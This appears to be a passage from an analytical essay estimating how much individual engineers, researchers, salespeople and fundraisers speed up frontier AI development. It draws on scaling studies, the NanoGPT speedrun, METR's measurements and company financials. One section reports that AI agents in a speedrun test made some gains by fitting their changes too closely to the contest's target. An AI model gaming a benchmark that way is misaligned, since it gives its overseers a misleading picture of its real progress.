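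Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, accepts the main finding in *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* and thinks the paper may understate it. Gundlach and colleagues assigned a fixed gain of 2 times to mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each word. Two other papers put the gain at 7 times and 20 times in large runs and found that it grows with compute. Forethought also calculates, from figures in the paper's earlier version, that efficiency would have improved 155-fold instead of 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025 if compute had stayed at a low fixed level.

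### The case for better data

Epoch AI reports a different explanation for fast software progress from the researcher Beren Millidge, who thinks most of it came from data. Companies used to train on raw web pages. Now they filter the pages heavily, pay experts to write examples, and have models write more, all aimed at the tasks customers care about. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data and training environments, which they would be unlikely to do if it didn't work. Distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's output as DistilBERT did from BERT, can also save a lot of compute.

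The data explanation makes the large totals easier to believe. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so tenfold progress each year would imply a million-fold gain in efficiency between them. The two models' designs don't differ enough to make that plausible.

OpenAI spent about $43,000 training GPT-2 in 2019, and Andrej Karpathy's nanochat matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* attributes this 600-fold saving to cheaper hardware (6 times), better learning algorithms (5 times), software adapted to the chips (2.5 times) and better data (8 times). The author, who has no experience training language models, chose these numbers so that they multiply to 600. The split suggests that better data could have contributed the most, but it doesn't measure each contribution.

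The direct evidence that better data drives progress is weaker than one would expect from the amount spent on it. Gundlach and colleagues cite a large comparison in which most of the older web datasets were within a factor of three of each other in efficiency, although the makers of a new dataset reported a tenfold gain. A paper cited by Forethought found that filtering data helps small training runs but can hurt very large ones, where keeping all the data may be best. Some studies that try to exclude distilled models and synthetic data still find very fast progress.

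Both explanations could be largely right, because they concern different results. Gundlach and colleagues measured how well models predict text, and covered innovations only through 2023. Expert examples of legal work or debugging may do little for average text prediction but still make a model much better at those tasks. Such data has also become more important since 2023. Epoch AI points out that capabilities recently improved over a year when training compute grew little, which better data explains more easily than scale-dependent algorithms do.

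Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year had each used less than 10^26 operations of training compute, and many far less. These include models that advanced the frontier, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. This further suggests that people shouldn't judge progress by the size of the final training run alone. Compute still matters, because a company also needs it for the thousands of experiments that come before that run.

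### Does post-training still matter less?

80,000 Hours made its judgement about post-training in August 2024, a month before OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares reasoning models with earlier ones on four measures: a general capability index, a mathematics index, the length of tasks that models can complete, and a set of unusual machine-learning problems. On the first three, reasoning models started with a sudden jump and then improved about two to three times as fast as other models. Progress did not accelerate on the machine-learning problems, where models get five attempts and no outside tools. The gains may also be narrower than they look, because the three faster measures rely mainly on mathematics and programming, which are well suited to reinforcement learning because a computer can check the answers.

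The timing alone can't prove that post-training was responsible, because companies began to use more reinforcement learning and to let models think for longer in the same few months. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* also puts the change in its general index at April 2024, some months before o1, although a break in such noisy data is hard to date exactly.

Kaplan's December 2026 figures are more revealing because they separate the two stages of training. Pre-training loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, so two models with the same loss started post-training from about the same point. The Chinese technology column *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？* (极客慢生活, 2026) lists the loss of several OpenAI models next to their scores on Anthropic's internal capability index.

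| OpenAI model | Pre-training loss (lower is better) | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have nearly the same loss, but scores rise by 22 points across the three. GPT-4.5 had much better pre-training than o3 but scored 12 points lower. Anthropic's scores rose from 130 to 140 between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with almost no change in loss. Part of the gain comes from the extra compute that reasoning models use when they answer, but they had to learn to use it in post-training. So the 80,000 Hours judgement was wrong for the period that followed it, at least for reinforcement learning on reasoning and code.

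The case for pre-training is still strong, though. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that the many techniques in modern AI mostly harness an intelligence that comes from learning to predict a very large body of data. To support this, he published OpenAI's own prediction losses, which fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.76, the level at which models began to solve open mathematical problems, according to The Rupture Brief's article *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026).

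Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads the same curve as showing that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning, and that pre-training has been improving quickly again since GPT-5.3. Anthropic may be seeing something similar. 机器之心 reports that an unreleased model from November 2026 has both a much lower loss and a much higher capability score than the company's best public model. A rule that ranked post-training above pre-training based on 2024 and 2025 could therefore go out of date as quickly as the opposite rule did.

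The two stages also depend on each other. Reinforcement learning has nothing to strengthen if a model never succeeds at a task. Forethought cites several studies in which small models stop improving under reinforcement learning much earlier than large ones. Better pre-training therefore helps post-training teams. However, Kaplan expects companies to switch effort between the stages when they have to. He warns that if they agreed to limit only pre-training loss, they would scale up reinforcement learning instead, which he thinks may be more dangerous.

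### What this means for each technical job

As of late 2026, the evidence for large recent gains is strongest for reinforcement learning and the material it uses, followed by pre-training on more compute. These gains come from whole fields of work, so they help show where a good worker has the most room to contribute, but not how much any one person adds.

Post-training covers very different jobs. Someone who finds a way to make reinforcement learning work on month-long research projects is doing bottleneck work by almost any definition. Someone who makes a chatbot less wordy or corrects its tone probably isn't, although that work, like some alignment techniques, can sell more subscriptions. A candidate can ask what the team wants its models to be able to do next year that they can't do now.

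The same applies to people who build training data and environments. A realistic environment for long software projects may teach a model a skill that no amount of web text would, while another thousand examples of a task that models already do well will add little. An outside supplier's work can also have unusually large spillovers, because the supplier may sell similar environments to several frontier companies and speed them all up. Advisers who rate jobs by how much they resemble research would probably overlook this work.

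Scaling and infrastructure engineers are easy to underrate too. Larger training runs get more out of scale-dependent designs like the transformer, and larger experiments make it easier to notice new ones. Much of this work never appears in estimates of software progress, because outsiders see only that the company used more compute. But the gains are limited, since nobody can use more than 100% of a chip. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives a rough guess that tuning may make a hasty first version 20 times faster and a mature one perhaps 3 times faster. Some of the work is trivial. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small model quickly, a newer version of a standard software library brought a 9% gain. An engineer who gets a huge new cluster working months early therefore adds far more than one who tunes an old system.

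Research on architectures and optimisers usually produces small gains and occasionally very large ones. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written that frontier companies often find improvements of about 1.2 times, sometimes 2 times, and rarely 10 times. Gundlach and colleagues found nothing close to 10 among the refinements they tested, but their list ends in 2023 and includes only methods known outside the companies. Most researchers in this field will probably add little, and the average depends on a few who add a great deal. Applicants can't know in advance which group they will be in, although a strong record should raise their estimate of how much they would add.

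Scale-dependence also affects k, the share of the work that wouldn't have happened anyway. Forethought imagines a world where nobody had discovered the transformer by 2026. Even a badly built one would beat an LSTM by perhaps 100 times, so somebody would surely notice. If this is typical, a researcher who finds such an idea brings it forward by a limited time, because growing compute would soon have made it obvious to others. An expert who finds a subtle improvement that others would miss brings it forward by longer, but such improvements tend to be smaller.

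Work on running models more cheaply has the least direct effect on the frontier. The cost of getting an answer of a given quality has been falling about threefold a year, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* attributes most of this to distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a large one. Distillation helps customers and companies behind the frontier, but it doesn't improve the best model. Work on efficiency now matters more to the frontier, however, because in reinforcement learning a model makes many attempts at each task during training. An engineer who halves the computation needed for each attempt lets the company run twice as many on the same chips, even if the job advertisement mentions only faster answers for customers.

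## How much does one training-efficiency engineer add?

Training-efficiency engineers reduce the compute a company needs for a given capability, the work that worries Expert 6 most. Their jobs are also the easiest to estimate c for, the days of progress a worker adds at the company, because they can often express their results as a percentage. For a typical engineer at a frontier company, c is probably between a few hours and a few days per year of work, though a few people add weeks.

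### What the engineer changes

A training run repeats one cycle many thousands of times. In each cycle, the model predicts each next word in a batch of text, and the chips calculate the loss and adjust the model's weights to reduce it. Some engineers make each cycle faster. They may rewrite the data loading so that chips don't have to wait for text, or rewrite kernels, the short programs that carry out operations on a chip, such as multiplying two tables of numbers. Moving numbers in and out of memory often takes longer than the arithmetic, so a kernel that does two operations each time it loads the numbers can save a lot of time. Lowering numerical precision also helps, because a number stored in 8 bits instead of 16 is quicker to move, although too much rounding can ruin the training. Other engineers reduce the number of cycles. A better optimiser might reach the same loss after 90,000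 cycles instead of 100,000.

A large saving in one part of a training run can be a small saving overall. In 2025, Google DeepMind introduced AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models improve computer programs by trial and error. A programmer supplies a starting program and an automatic test that scores it. The language models propose changes, the system runs and scores each new version, and the best correct programs become the starting points for the next round (*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs*, 2026). Google DeepMind reported in its 2025 paper that AlphaEvolve made a kernel for its Gemini models 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. These figures imply that the kernel took up only about a twentieth of the run.

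If a change frees one day of chip time in a 100-day training run, the company can still train for the full 100 days and get a slightly better model. It can also give the spare day to researchers to test more ideas for the next model. Or it can serve more customers or rent fewer chips, which advances the frontier only if the money earned or saved later pays for research.

### Turning a saving into days

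The simplest case is a saving that goes entirely into a better model. Effective compute grows every year by some factor G. A saving that raises it by a fraction x gives the company today what ordinary growth would have brought a little later. After t days of ordinary growth, effective compute has multiplied by G^(t/365). Setting this equal to 1 + x and solving for t gives

days gained = 365 × ln(1 + x) / ln(G)

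where ln is the natural logarithm. If better software multiplies effective compute by 10 in a year and larger training runs multiply it by 5, G is 50. A 1% gain is then worth 365 × 0.00995 / 3.91, or about 0.9 days. If G is only 10, the same gain is worth about 1.6 days, because ordinary growth would have taken longer to provide it.

| Gain in efficiency | Days gained if G = 50 | If G = 30 | If G = 10 |
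|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| 5% | 4.6 | 5.2 | 7.7 |
| 20% | 17 | 20 | 29 |
| 100% (twice as efficient) | 65 | 74 | 110 |

Fivefold growth in compute may be too high for 2026. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, wrote in the middle of the year that compute was tripling annually. Anthropic's spending on compute has grown about fourfold a year, although spending is an imperfect guide because chip prices change. If compute triples and software progress is tenfold, G is 30. The rate of software progress is much less certain. Epoch AI's range is 2 to 50 times a year, but if compute triples, moving from the bottom of that range to the top only reduces the value of a 1% gain from 2 days to 0.7.

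Savings that go into experiments can be worth about as much. If every experiment needs 1% less compute, researchers can run about 1% more of them. With Greenblatt's exponent of 0.45 for research compute, software progress speeds up by about 0.45%. Over a year, with G at 50, that also comes to roughly one day.

These figures apply only to improvements that work in the largest training runs and stay in use. If a company abandons an improvement when it changes chips, that improvement won't make its later models arrive sooner.

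### The NanoGPT speedrun

Frontier companies don't publish how long their engineers take to find a 1% gain. The best public evidence comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small model, with about 124 million weights, to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Contestants may change most parts of the training, including the model's design, the optimiser and the kernels, but not the data or the target loss. Each record builds on the one before. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 people set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 86 seconds, a 31-fold speedup.

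In April 2026, a researcher at METR used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, to help classify each record by the source of its idea and by how original the idea was. An "imported" idea comes straight from a paper or a software library, an "adapted" one needed significant changes, and an "invented" one originated in the contest. Imported ideas made training 6.7 times faster, adapted ideas 3 times and invented ideas 1.6 times. These factors multiply to roughly the total speedup. The researcher also rated ideas as shallow, moderate, deep or breakthrough. Shallow and moderate ideas together made training about 21 times faster. One contestant gained 30% mainly by switching to a newly released library.

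Original ideas have still been important. A contestant invented the Muon optimiser for the third record, and developers later used it to train large Chinese models such as Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. Inventions became more common once contestants had used up the known methods, rising from one of the first 20 records to a third of the later ones. The later records are therefore a better guide to work at a frontier company, which has usually adopted those methods already.

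In July, METR estimated how much labour these gains required. It interviewed two prolific contestants, who recalled spending 142 hours on six of their records. Those records brought a total improvement of 9.8%, so each 1% took about 14 hours. METR also had a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, estimate the hours behind every record from the code and discussion. The model's estimates came to about 10 hours for each 1%, but they were too low for the six records in the interviews, so METR multiplied them by 1.58 to match the contestants' figures. The result was 16 hours for each 1%, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

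The evidence for that number is thin. The correction is based on only six records, and METR's 95% interval for it is 1.07 to 2.62, which would make the answer between 11 and 26 hours. For one record, the contestant reported 40 hours of reading and experiments, but the model's estimate was about 7 because the final code change was short. The estimate also leaves out about 500 hours that one of the two contestants spent over the year thinking and talking about ideas in general. Spread over that person's 18 records, this adds 28 hours to each, more than the average of 24 hours the two contestants reported for the specific work.

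The cost of a gain also depends heavily on how much other people have already done. Before the nineteenth record, when contestants were mostly importing known techniques, each 1% gain cost only about $200. Across all the records, inventing a technique took about eight times as much effort per 1% gain as importing one. After the nineteenth record, the cost per 1% stayed surprisingly steady while training became twice as fast, but METR doubts this would hold over a wider range.

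### Why an engineer can't find a hundred such gains a year

Multiplying the gain from one improvement by the number an engineer has time to make in a year overstates what the engineer adds. A full-time engineer works about 2,000 hours a year, enough for 125 gains of 1% at 16 hours each. Together these would make training about 3.5 times as efficient, which would put the company 116 days ahead if G is 50. Four such engineers would account for more than a year of progress every year, but frontier companies have far more than four people working on efficiency and don't progress anywhere near that fast.

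Part of the explanation is that the contest's model is tiny and trains in under two minutes, so improving details that hardly matter in a run lasting months, such as the first few seconds of data loading, can set a record. Contestants also tune their settings to reach one particular loss. The contest's founder has said that some of the improvements probably won't work in larger models.

Size also affects testing. A contestant can try an idea many times in an afternoon, and the two people METR interviewed had each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on chips across all their records. One of them said the bottleneck was ideas, not compute. At a frontier company, the bottleneck is often compute. METR points out that researchers may not know how well a new pre-training method works on a frontier model until they have used millions of dollars' worth of compute. Small experiments can screen ideas cheaply,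 but hundreds of researchers may want the same chips for the larger tests. An engineer with ten good ideas might get enough compute to test only one a month or one a quarter, however quickly they can write the code.

Most ideas also fail. One contestant spent about three days trying some 30 ideas, and only one set a record. The 16 hours include time spent on failed ideas like these, but not the time of contestants who never set a record. A company also pays researchers who don't succeed, so an applicant who doesn't yet know whether they will succeed should use an average that includes unsuccessful researchers.

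Finally, the gains overlap, as they did in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments. The speedrun mostly avoids this problem because each contestant has to beat the latest version. In a company, two engineers may remove the same source of waste in the same month, one by writing a better kernel and the other by dropping the operation. Each can correctly report a 3% gain in tests, but the next model gets only one of those gains.

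### One researcher in 6,000

Another way to estimate c is to divide the field's annual progress by the number of people in it, as Expert 8's comparison with 6,000 conference authors suggests. If everyone contributed equally, each person would add 1/6,000 of a year's progress, or about 88 minutes, every year. A worker who speeds up AI by that amount would not need to do much good to make up for it.

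The technical staff at a leading company are a better group for this comparison than conference authors. Many conference authors work on problems that have little effect on the most capable models, and some of the people who have the most effect publish nothing. Suppose the company has 1,000 technical staff (an invented figure) and better software makes its training ten times as efficient in a year. Each person's average share is a gain of 0.23%, because 1.0023 multiplied by itself a thousand times is about ten. So an engineer who achieves a lasting 1% efficiency gain in the company's largest runs has contributed about four times as much as the average colleague.

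The thousand-and-first employee adds less than the average employee, because they need compute and compete with everyone else for ideas. Under Greenblatt's formula, 0.1% more labour speeds up software progress by about 0.055%. When software efficiency grows tenfold and compute grows fivefold, software accounts for 59% of the growth in effective compute. One additional employee therefore gains the company 365 × 0.00055 × 0.59 = 0.12 days of progress a year, or about three hours.

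Expert 9 makes a version of the usual reply, which is that researchers differ enormously. The speedrun provides some support for this. Ten of the 38 people who had set records by April 2026 produced 90% of the speedup, so on average each contributed about 25 times as much as each of the other 28. If a company's staff were that uneven, most new employees would each add well under an hour a year, and those in the top quarter would each add about ten hours.

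Those differences aren't all due to talent. Some contestants put in far more hours, and early ones could easily import existing techniques. The two people METR interviewed were skilled enough to set 30% of the records, but they produced only 12% of the total speedup, probably because they arrived after the large gains had been made. Timing matters at companies too, since someone who joins when a new training method is still crude has much more to improve than someone who joins two years later.

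Very large contributions are possible, however. One of the 1.2-fold improvements Amodei mentions is worth about 17 days when G is 50, and a quarter of the credit for it is worth about four. But applicants who have never made such a discovery shouldn't assume they will be in the top group, especially since companies already select hard for talent and most of their new colleagues will have been the best engineer at their last job.

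### What changes when AI does much of the research

All of these estimates treat research as something people do, but by late 2026 AI was doing a growing share of it. METR tried to measure the effect at Anthropic, where its staff spent 11 weeks between August and October examining internal data and held about 15 interviews. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

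Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not be surprised if the true speedup were near 1.3 or 3 times. On the main measure, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's general capability index, scores rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that other analyses of the data gave results between 1.1 and 2.9, and that the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other companies. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the current speedup and thought other factors had mattered more in late 2025.

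Outsiders can't check the most important parts of this. Anthropic removed evidence that included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, which someone would also need to estimate what an engineer at the company adds. The public figures cover the whole company and come mostly from tasks with clear answers. Still, the result surprised some well-informed people. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

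OpenAI's figures show that AI agents' help with research is uneven. In October 2026, its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, compared with 23% in March. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that they succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of tasks that involved writing inference code, the software that runs finished models. Writing inference code is close to an efficiency engineer's own job, so the agents did poorly at some of the work that would make training runs faster. Fortune (2026) reported in September that people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully.

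Agents have had limited success working on efficiency without human help. For its July study, METR gave several models the speedrun's code from March, 32 chips and up to $10,000 each. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress. Claude Opus 4.8 gained about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 about 1%, which is what one or two human records usually achieve. The contest's maintainer would have accepted only about half of those gains, because some of the changes were too closely fitted to the contest's target. He described the agents' work as "mostly fiddling with knobs". At METR's estimate of human costs, Opus 4.8 was a better buy than people only for budgets up to about $3,300, and GPT-5.5 only up to about $2,300. These limits depend heavily on the estimate, and fall below $200 if a 1% gain costs only $1,000 in human labour.

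Newer models also struggled to invent good training methods. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 2%, despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments.

These tests don't contradict the doubling at Anthropic. Epoch AI and METR tested agents that worked without people, while Anthropic's researchers choose the problems, hand over the parts that agents do well and discard bad results. A company can speed up a great deal this way before any agent can replace a good researcher. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though some of Anthropic's researchers saw early signs that it soon might.

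### How much faster are the researchers?

An estimate of one person's contribution also needs to account for how much more each researcher now gets done with AI. Kwa starts from Anthropic's report that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI doesn't help with the other half, their output rises by a factor of the square root of eight, or about 2.8. Because the supply of compute hasn't changed, Greenblatt's exponents imply that research moves only 1.77 times as fast.

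Eight times as much code may not be eight times as useful. In an earlier METR experiment, developers wrote more code for similar tasks when they could use AI. Kwa's rough central estimate of this effect is 1.83 times. Adjusting for it, and for AI helping more with unimportant code, lowers the gain in researchers' output to about twofold. Researchers may also be writing tools they would never have bothered with before and don't much need.

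Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its assessment, reasons in the opposite direction. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, starts with a doubling in overall progress and asks how much faster the researchers must have become:

- Part of the progress comes from growing training compute, which AI has not sped up. Software progress must therefore have become two to three times as fast.
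- Software progress needs both labour and compute for experiments. If they matter equally, labour must have increased by the square of that, or four to nine times.
- Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace requires still more labour. Cotra's rough guess for today is ten times.

Kwa and Cotra disagree less than their estimates suggest. Kwa's lower estimate covers only coding and is some months older, while Cotra's includes all the help researchers get. Anthropic's staff put the gain from its internal models at about 12 times, which fits Cotra's figure, but people are bad at judging such gains. In the earlier METR experiment, developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that surveys like Anthropic's mostly capture impressions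 and don't correspond to any clear measure of productivity.

### When AI raises one person's contribution

Suppose AI makes all 1,000 technical staff at the invented company ten times as productive and doubles the company's pace. This doesn't multiply c by ten, because a new employee is still one of about a thousand. The employee produces much more in a year, but so does everyone else, and a day of progress now represents more capability than before. The answer rises only from about three hours to four, and it rises because software now accounts for more of the company's progress.

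The result is very different if agents work mostly by themselves. If they do as much work as 9,000 additional researchers, one more person is one worker in 10,000 and adds less than half an hour a year. The result therefore depends most on whether AI makes human work more productive or does the same work alongside people.

AI increases a person's contribution most when they get more out of it than their colleagues do. Fortune reports that a few people at OpenAI were comfortable running many agents, while most used them sparingly and hesitantly. Some researchers were using up to $23,000 worth of AI a day, about ten times the median. High spending doesn't prove high output, but if a few people can direct dozens of agents well, differences in output between researchers may grow.

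AI also raises the value of whatever agents can't do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) says people still set research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up. When agents can write the code for 50 experiments in a day, a researcher can save a lot of compute by picking the three worth running, or waste it just as quickly by choosing badly.

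Scarce compute can either lower or raise the value of an efficiency engineer's work. In most of METR's speedrun tests, agents ran so many experiments that these accounted for 70% to 90% of the cost. If agents produce more ideas than the company has chips to test, another engineer with more ideas adds little. But an engineer who cuts the compute needed for every experiment by 5% lets the agents test more of their ideas. Compute savings therefore become more valuable as AI labour becomes plentiful, as long as people are better than agents at finding them.

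That advantage may not last. Agents already do much of the tuning that once gave junior engineers their first successes, and they can test hundreds of variants in a few days. GPT-5.5 tried about 650 in METR's test. An engineer can't add a gain that an agent has already found. Each gain also saves less time when the field moves faster. If AI doubles the pace of progress, effective compute that used to grow 50-fold in a year grows 2,500-fold, and a 1% saving brings progress forward by about 11 hours instead of 22.

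An applicant can get some idea of which effect will be larger by asking how the team spends its week. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) recommend in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that companies track how researchers divide their time and how much of the research budget goes to compute instead of staff. If a team's engineers mostly wait for chips while agents queue up experiments, the team has little need for another person to write code but may benefit a lot from someone who can halve the compute each experiment needs.

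## Do sales and fundraising pay for faster development?

Engineers need chips to test their ideas, and someone has to pay for the chips. At Anthropic, most of that money came from investors until recently. According to press reports collected by Epoch AI, the company was on course to spend about $9.7 billion in 2025 and earn $4.5 billion. But Mowshowitz finds that its cash flow was positive by $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026. Customers were by then paying for the current work, and the company was saving investors' money for later.

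Anthropic also reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for those six months, but almost all of it is an accounting effect. Mowshowitz explains that the company had to revalue notes it had issued to investors because its shares had risen in value.

### Where the money goes

Anthropic earned $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Most of the $8.9 billion it spent on compute and infrastructure went to research and development. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) puts the share spent on serving customers at less than a third. Compute and infrastructure spending rose from 48% of revenue in the second quarter to 58% in the third, according to a short report from the Chinese technology outlet 钛媒体, *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026).

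The figures for OpenAI are older and rely more on press reports and estimates.

| | Revenue | Compute for research and training | Compute for serving customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.5 billion | $4.1 billion | – |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $16.3 billion | more than $4.5 billion | less than $3 billion |
| OpenAI, 2024 | – | about $5 billion | $1.8 billion |
| OpenAI, 2025 | – | about $9 billion (projected) | about the same |

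Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $500 million in 2024 on the training runs that produce finished models, roughly 10% of its spending on research compute. The rest went to smaller experiments, basic research and the production of synthetic data, so some of the money for compute is also money for data. If most of the cost is in finding out what works, a rival that learns the answer can get the same result for much less money, and the leader's investors have partly paid for the rival's progress.

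### What $10 million in sales adds

Suppose a salesperson signs a customer who pays Anthropic $10 million over a year. That is a very good sale. Rijo reports that only about 250 customers spend more than that, out of more than 11,900 that spend at least $100,000. The effect on research can be estimated in four steps:

1. Compute takes 58% of revenue. If research gets 60% of the compute, which is an assumption based on Downing's figures, about 35% of revenue pays for research compute. The sale adds $3.5 million.
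2. At the third-quarter rate, Anthropic spends about $40 billion a year on compute, or $24 billion on research compute. The sale increases this by about 0.015%.
3. A 1% increase in research compute for a year is worth about 1.9 days when effective compute grows 50-fold a year. Roughly half of that comes from larger training runs and half from extra experiments.
4. An increase of 0.015% is therefore worth about 40 minutes.

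The same reasoning gives a rule for larger sums:

days gained = 190 × ln(1 + x)

where x is the increase in research compute over the year, as a fraction. The rule assumes that the company can buy the extra compute at its usual price, which is doubtful in 2026.

The 40-minute estimate could be too low. Serving customers cost Anthropic at most 18 cents per dollar of revenue in the first half of the year. If the company spent everything left over on research compute, the sale would add $8.2 million, raising the estimate to about an hour and a half. The customer may also spend more later. Rijo reports a net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning that customers from a year earlier were spending nine times as much. But the company's compute spending also grew about fourfold in that time, so an account that grew ninefold would have a little more than twice its original effect.

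There are stronger reasons to think it is too high. Some sales go through cloud companies such as Amazon and Google, which keep a share. According to Futurum Group's analyst note *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, Anthropic counts the full price as revenue and records the cloud company's share as a marketing cost. A salesperson who reports $10 million in sales may therefore have brought in noticeably less. A signed contract doesn't guarantee much revenue either, because most customers pay only for what they use.

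Above all, the salesperson may not have caused the sale. Anthropic's revenue grew by 144% between the first and second quarters of 2026 and by 47% between the second and third. Nolan (2026) covers the slowdown in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, and Mowshowitz blames it mainly on the models, because users disliked several of Anthropic's releases and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. The sales staff were presumably as good at their jobs as before. If three quarters of the $10 million would have come in without this salesperson, they brought the company's next model forward by about ten minutes.

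An additional technical employee, by comparison, gains the company roughly three hours a year. To match that, a salesperson would have to bring in about $45 million that the company would otherwise have missed. Few can do that by selling to individual customers, but a senior manager might do it by arranging for another company to sell the models. A partnership that brings in an extra $1 billion a year would gain the company nearly three days.

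### What a $10 billion funding round adds

In 2025, Anthropic spent about 42% of its budget on training models. If it spent a new $10 billion in the same proportions within a year, $4.2 billion would go to research compute. That would increase its 2026 research compute by 17.5%, or 31 days under the rule.

The same round would have had a much larger effect in 2025, when it would have doubled the company's research compute. The rule gives a speedup of about 134 days, although it is less reliable for such a large increase, and the company might not have been able to buy enough chips. A fundraiser's effect therefore depends on how much money the company already has. The person who closes a company's first billion-dollar round may well accelerate it more than someone who later raises ten times as much.

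Nobody on the fundraising team can claim all 31 days. If the round needs both a negotiator and a chief scientist whose results convince the investors, each can truthfully say "without me, the company would be a month behind". But adding their claims together would count two months of acceleration when the deal provided one month.

The Shapley value is a standard way to divide the credit. It averages how much each person adds on joining, over every order in which the participants could have joined. If two people are both essential to the deal, the second to join completes it and adds 31 days, while the first adds nothing, so each gets half, or 15.5 days. With ten essential people, each would get about three days.

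These shares are useful for adding up the effects of many employees. Someone deciding whether to take a job needs to estimate how much less money the company would raise, or how much later it would raise it, if they said no. For most people on a fundraising team, the difference is probably close to zero. Anthropic's share sale involved 22 banks, and any competent analyst could have prepared the financial tables. But if a chief financial officer persuades investors to put in $10.5 billion instead of $10 billion, the extra $500 million speeds up development by about 1.4 days under the same assumptions. That is more than most engineers add in a year, and raising the extra money may take only a few weeks.

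### Is money still the limit?

By late 2026, it was hard to argue that Anthropic lacked cash. Its $131 billion could have paid for more than three years of compute at the third-quarter rate, even before the share sale raised another $81.3 billion. (Not every dollar of a share sale necessarily reaches the company. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) warns that it gets nothing for shares that existing owners sell.)

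Anthropic hadn't ordered enough chips in time, so it rented $5 billion of compute at short notice in the third quarter. It had the money to order more in advance, so it probably underestimated how much it would need, or couldn't get enough. Demand across the wider market was also still greater than supply in November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* identifies the factories' main bottlenecks in 2025 as advanced packaging, which joins the parts of a chip together, and high-bandwidth memory. Money can relieve such shortages, but only after someone has built more production lines.

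Electricity may also be a limit. Epoch AI puts the power for OpenAI's computers at 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, about as much as 1.5 million American homes use. A company that needs several times as much a year or two later can't just buy it when the chips arrive.

So another $10 billion in cash for Anthropic would probably have added far less than 31 days in 2026. But over a longer period, money becomes scarce again. Rubio-Licht reports that about $448 billion of the company's commitments, an average of more than $100 billion a year, fall before the end of 2030. Its savings and the proceeds of the share sale cover less than half of that. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) adds that the total the company gave for all years leaves out another $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated compute payments. Customers or new investors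 will have to provide the rest.

Money also affects development before anyone spends it. A supplier will only build a data centre for a customer that looks able to pay for it years later, so a large funding round or a year of fast sales growth can help a company get more chips later. This makes the effect of fundraising slower and harder to measure, but it could still be large.

### Why compute deals can matter more

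When an AI company has enough cash but too few chips, the people who negotiate for chips may speed up development more than those who raise money. Anthropic's commitment to Google's cloud service rose from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion in the week between its first filing and its amendment, Rijo reports. The $6.8 billion increase is more than two thirds of a $10 billion funding round, although the company will pay it over several years.

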